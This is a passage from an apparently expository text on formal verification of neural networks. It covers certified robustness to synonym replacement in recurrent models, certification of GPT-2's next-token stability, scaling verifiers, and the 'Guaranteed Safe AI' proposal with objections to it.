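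Robustness to synonym replacement can be stated precisely as the requirement that the predicted class stay the same for every combination of permitted replacements. If each of 100 words has eight alternatives, there are about 10^95 combinations. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) covers them by putting a box around the embeddings of each word and its synonyms, then propagating the boxes through the model.

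They study models that read a text one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. In simplified form, each memory value h follows

new h = a·h + u,

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the model retains and u comes from the current token. If a is exactly 0.9 and the permitted synonyms can change u by at most 0.01, the uncertainty in h grows towards 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 and never exceeds it, however long the text. In the real models a may also depend on the token, which adds another term, but the same reasoning gives a finite limit.

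The resulting certificates hold for contexts of unlimited length, but only of certain kinds. Some cover any number of repetitions of a given passage, even if each copy uses different synonyms. Others cover every text built from a chosen set of tokens, but in the tests these were informative mainly when the set contained a single token. On one task, small models of a type called minGRU kept most of their certificates under repetition, with more than 80% accuracy on unaltered text in every training run. The accuracy of models based on Mamba, a better-known design, fell below 78% in two of three runs. The guarantee is also limited to synonyms from a list of at most eight neighbours per word, chosen by distance between embeddings. It does not cover attacks that add a sentence or reorder one.

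Work on transformers, the design behind most large language models, has covered larger networks but weaker properties. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether the most likely next token of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, stays the same when the embeddings change slightly. At ε = 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. A change that small probably does not turn one word into another, so the property is far narrower than robustness to synonyms.

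The 40% is also not strictly proven, because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor that its designers chose by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the samples, but it needed a factor of 2 to eliminate false certificates in tests on 150 texts at three radii each. By the 3/n rule, finding no false certificates in 150 texts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2% on similar texts.

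Verifiers have proved properties of VGG-16, which has slightly more weights than GPT-2, but transformers are harder to bound, as the contest's vision transformers showed. Memory is also a limit. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note that standard implementations of IBP and CROWN must hold a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds on one graphics processor. They adapt two techniques from the training of large models to spread this data over several processors. In the same year, Duong, Le and Nguyen proposed ZonoGPT, a way to represent sets of values, meant for large GPT models.

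More memory would allow bounds on larger models, but a proof that the next token is stable would still not show that a conversation is harmless.

### Proving safety against a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose defining safety by an AI system's effects on the world instead of by its text. Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. They argue that a lack of observed failures in testing is not enough, because a capable system will meet situations that no tester tried and a single failure could be catastrophic.

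Bak and Tran's collision-avoidance analysis is a small example of this form, with equations of motion as the model of the world and a minimum separation as the specification. Writing these down made the assumptions visible, whereas a failed attack on a network produces no comparable statement of assumptions to inspect.

The most serious objection is that the proof depends on how well the model describes the world. If a model of traffic lets other drivers do anything, a collision is always possible and no car can be proved safe. If the model assumes that other drivers brake in time, the proof does not cover drivers who don't. Supporters can answer that a model need not be exact as long as it includes everything that can happen, and that a monitor can switch to a simple fallback when an assumption fails. That works where engineers know the physics and a safe fallback exists, as with a vehicle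 that can stop. It is much less convincing for a system that gives advice, since the system's effects depend on what millions of people do with that advice.

The specification is again a difficulty, because "no collision" can be expressed in distances, but people do not agree on any quantity that captures "no serious harm to society". A third objection is that verifying even a small network can take more computation than is available. However, a developer could have an unverified AI model design a small controller and then verify only the controller, since the proof would not depend on how the controller was designed.

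By 2026, verifiers could carry out this programme only for small systems, such as the simulated quadrotors described earlier. No comparable proof exists for a general-purpose language model, because nobody has written the model of the world or the specification that a verifier would need.
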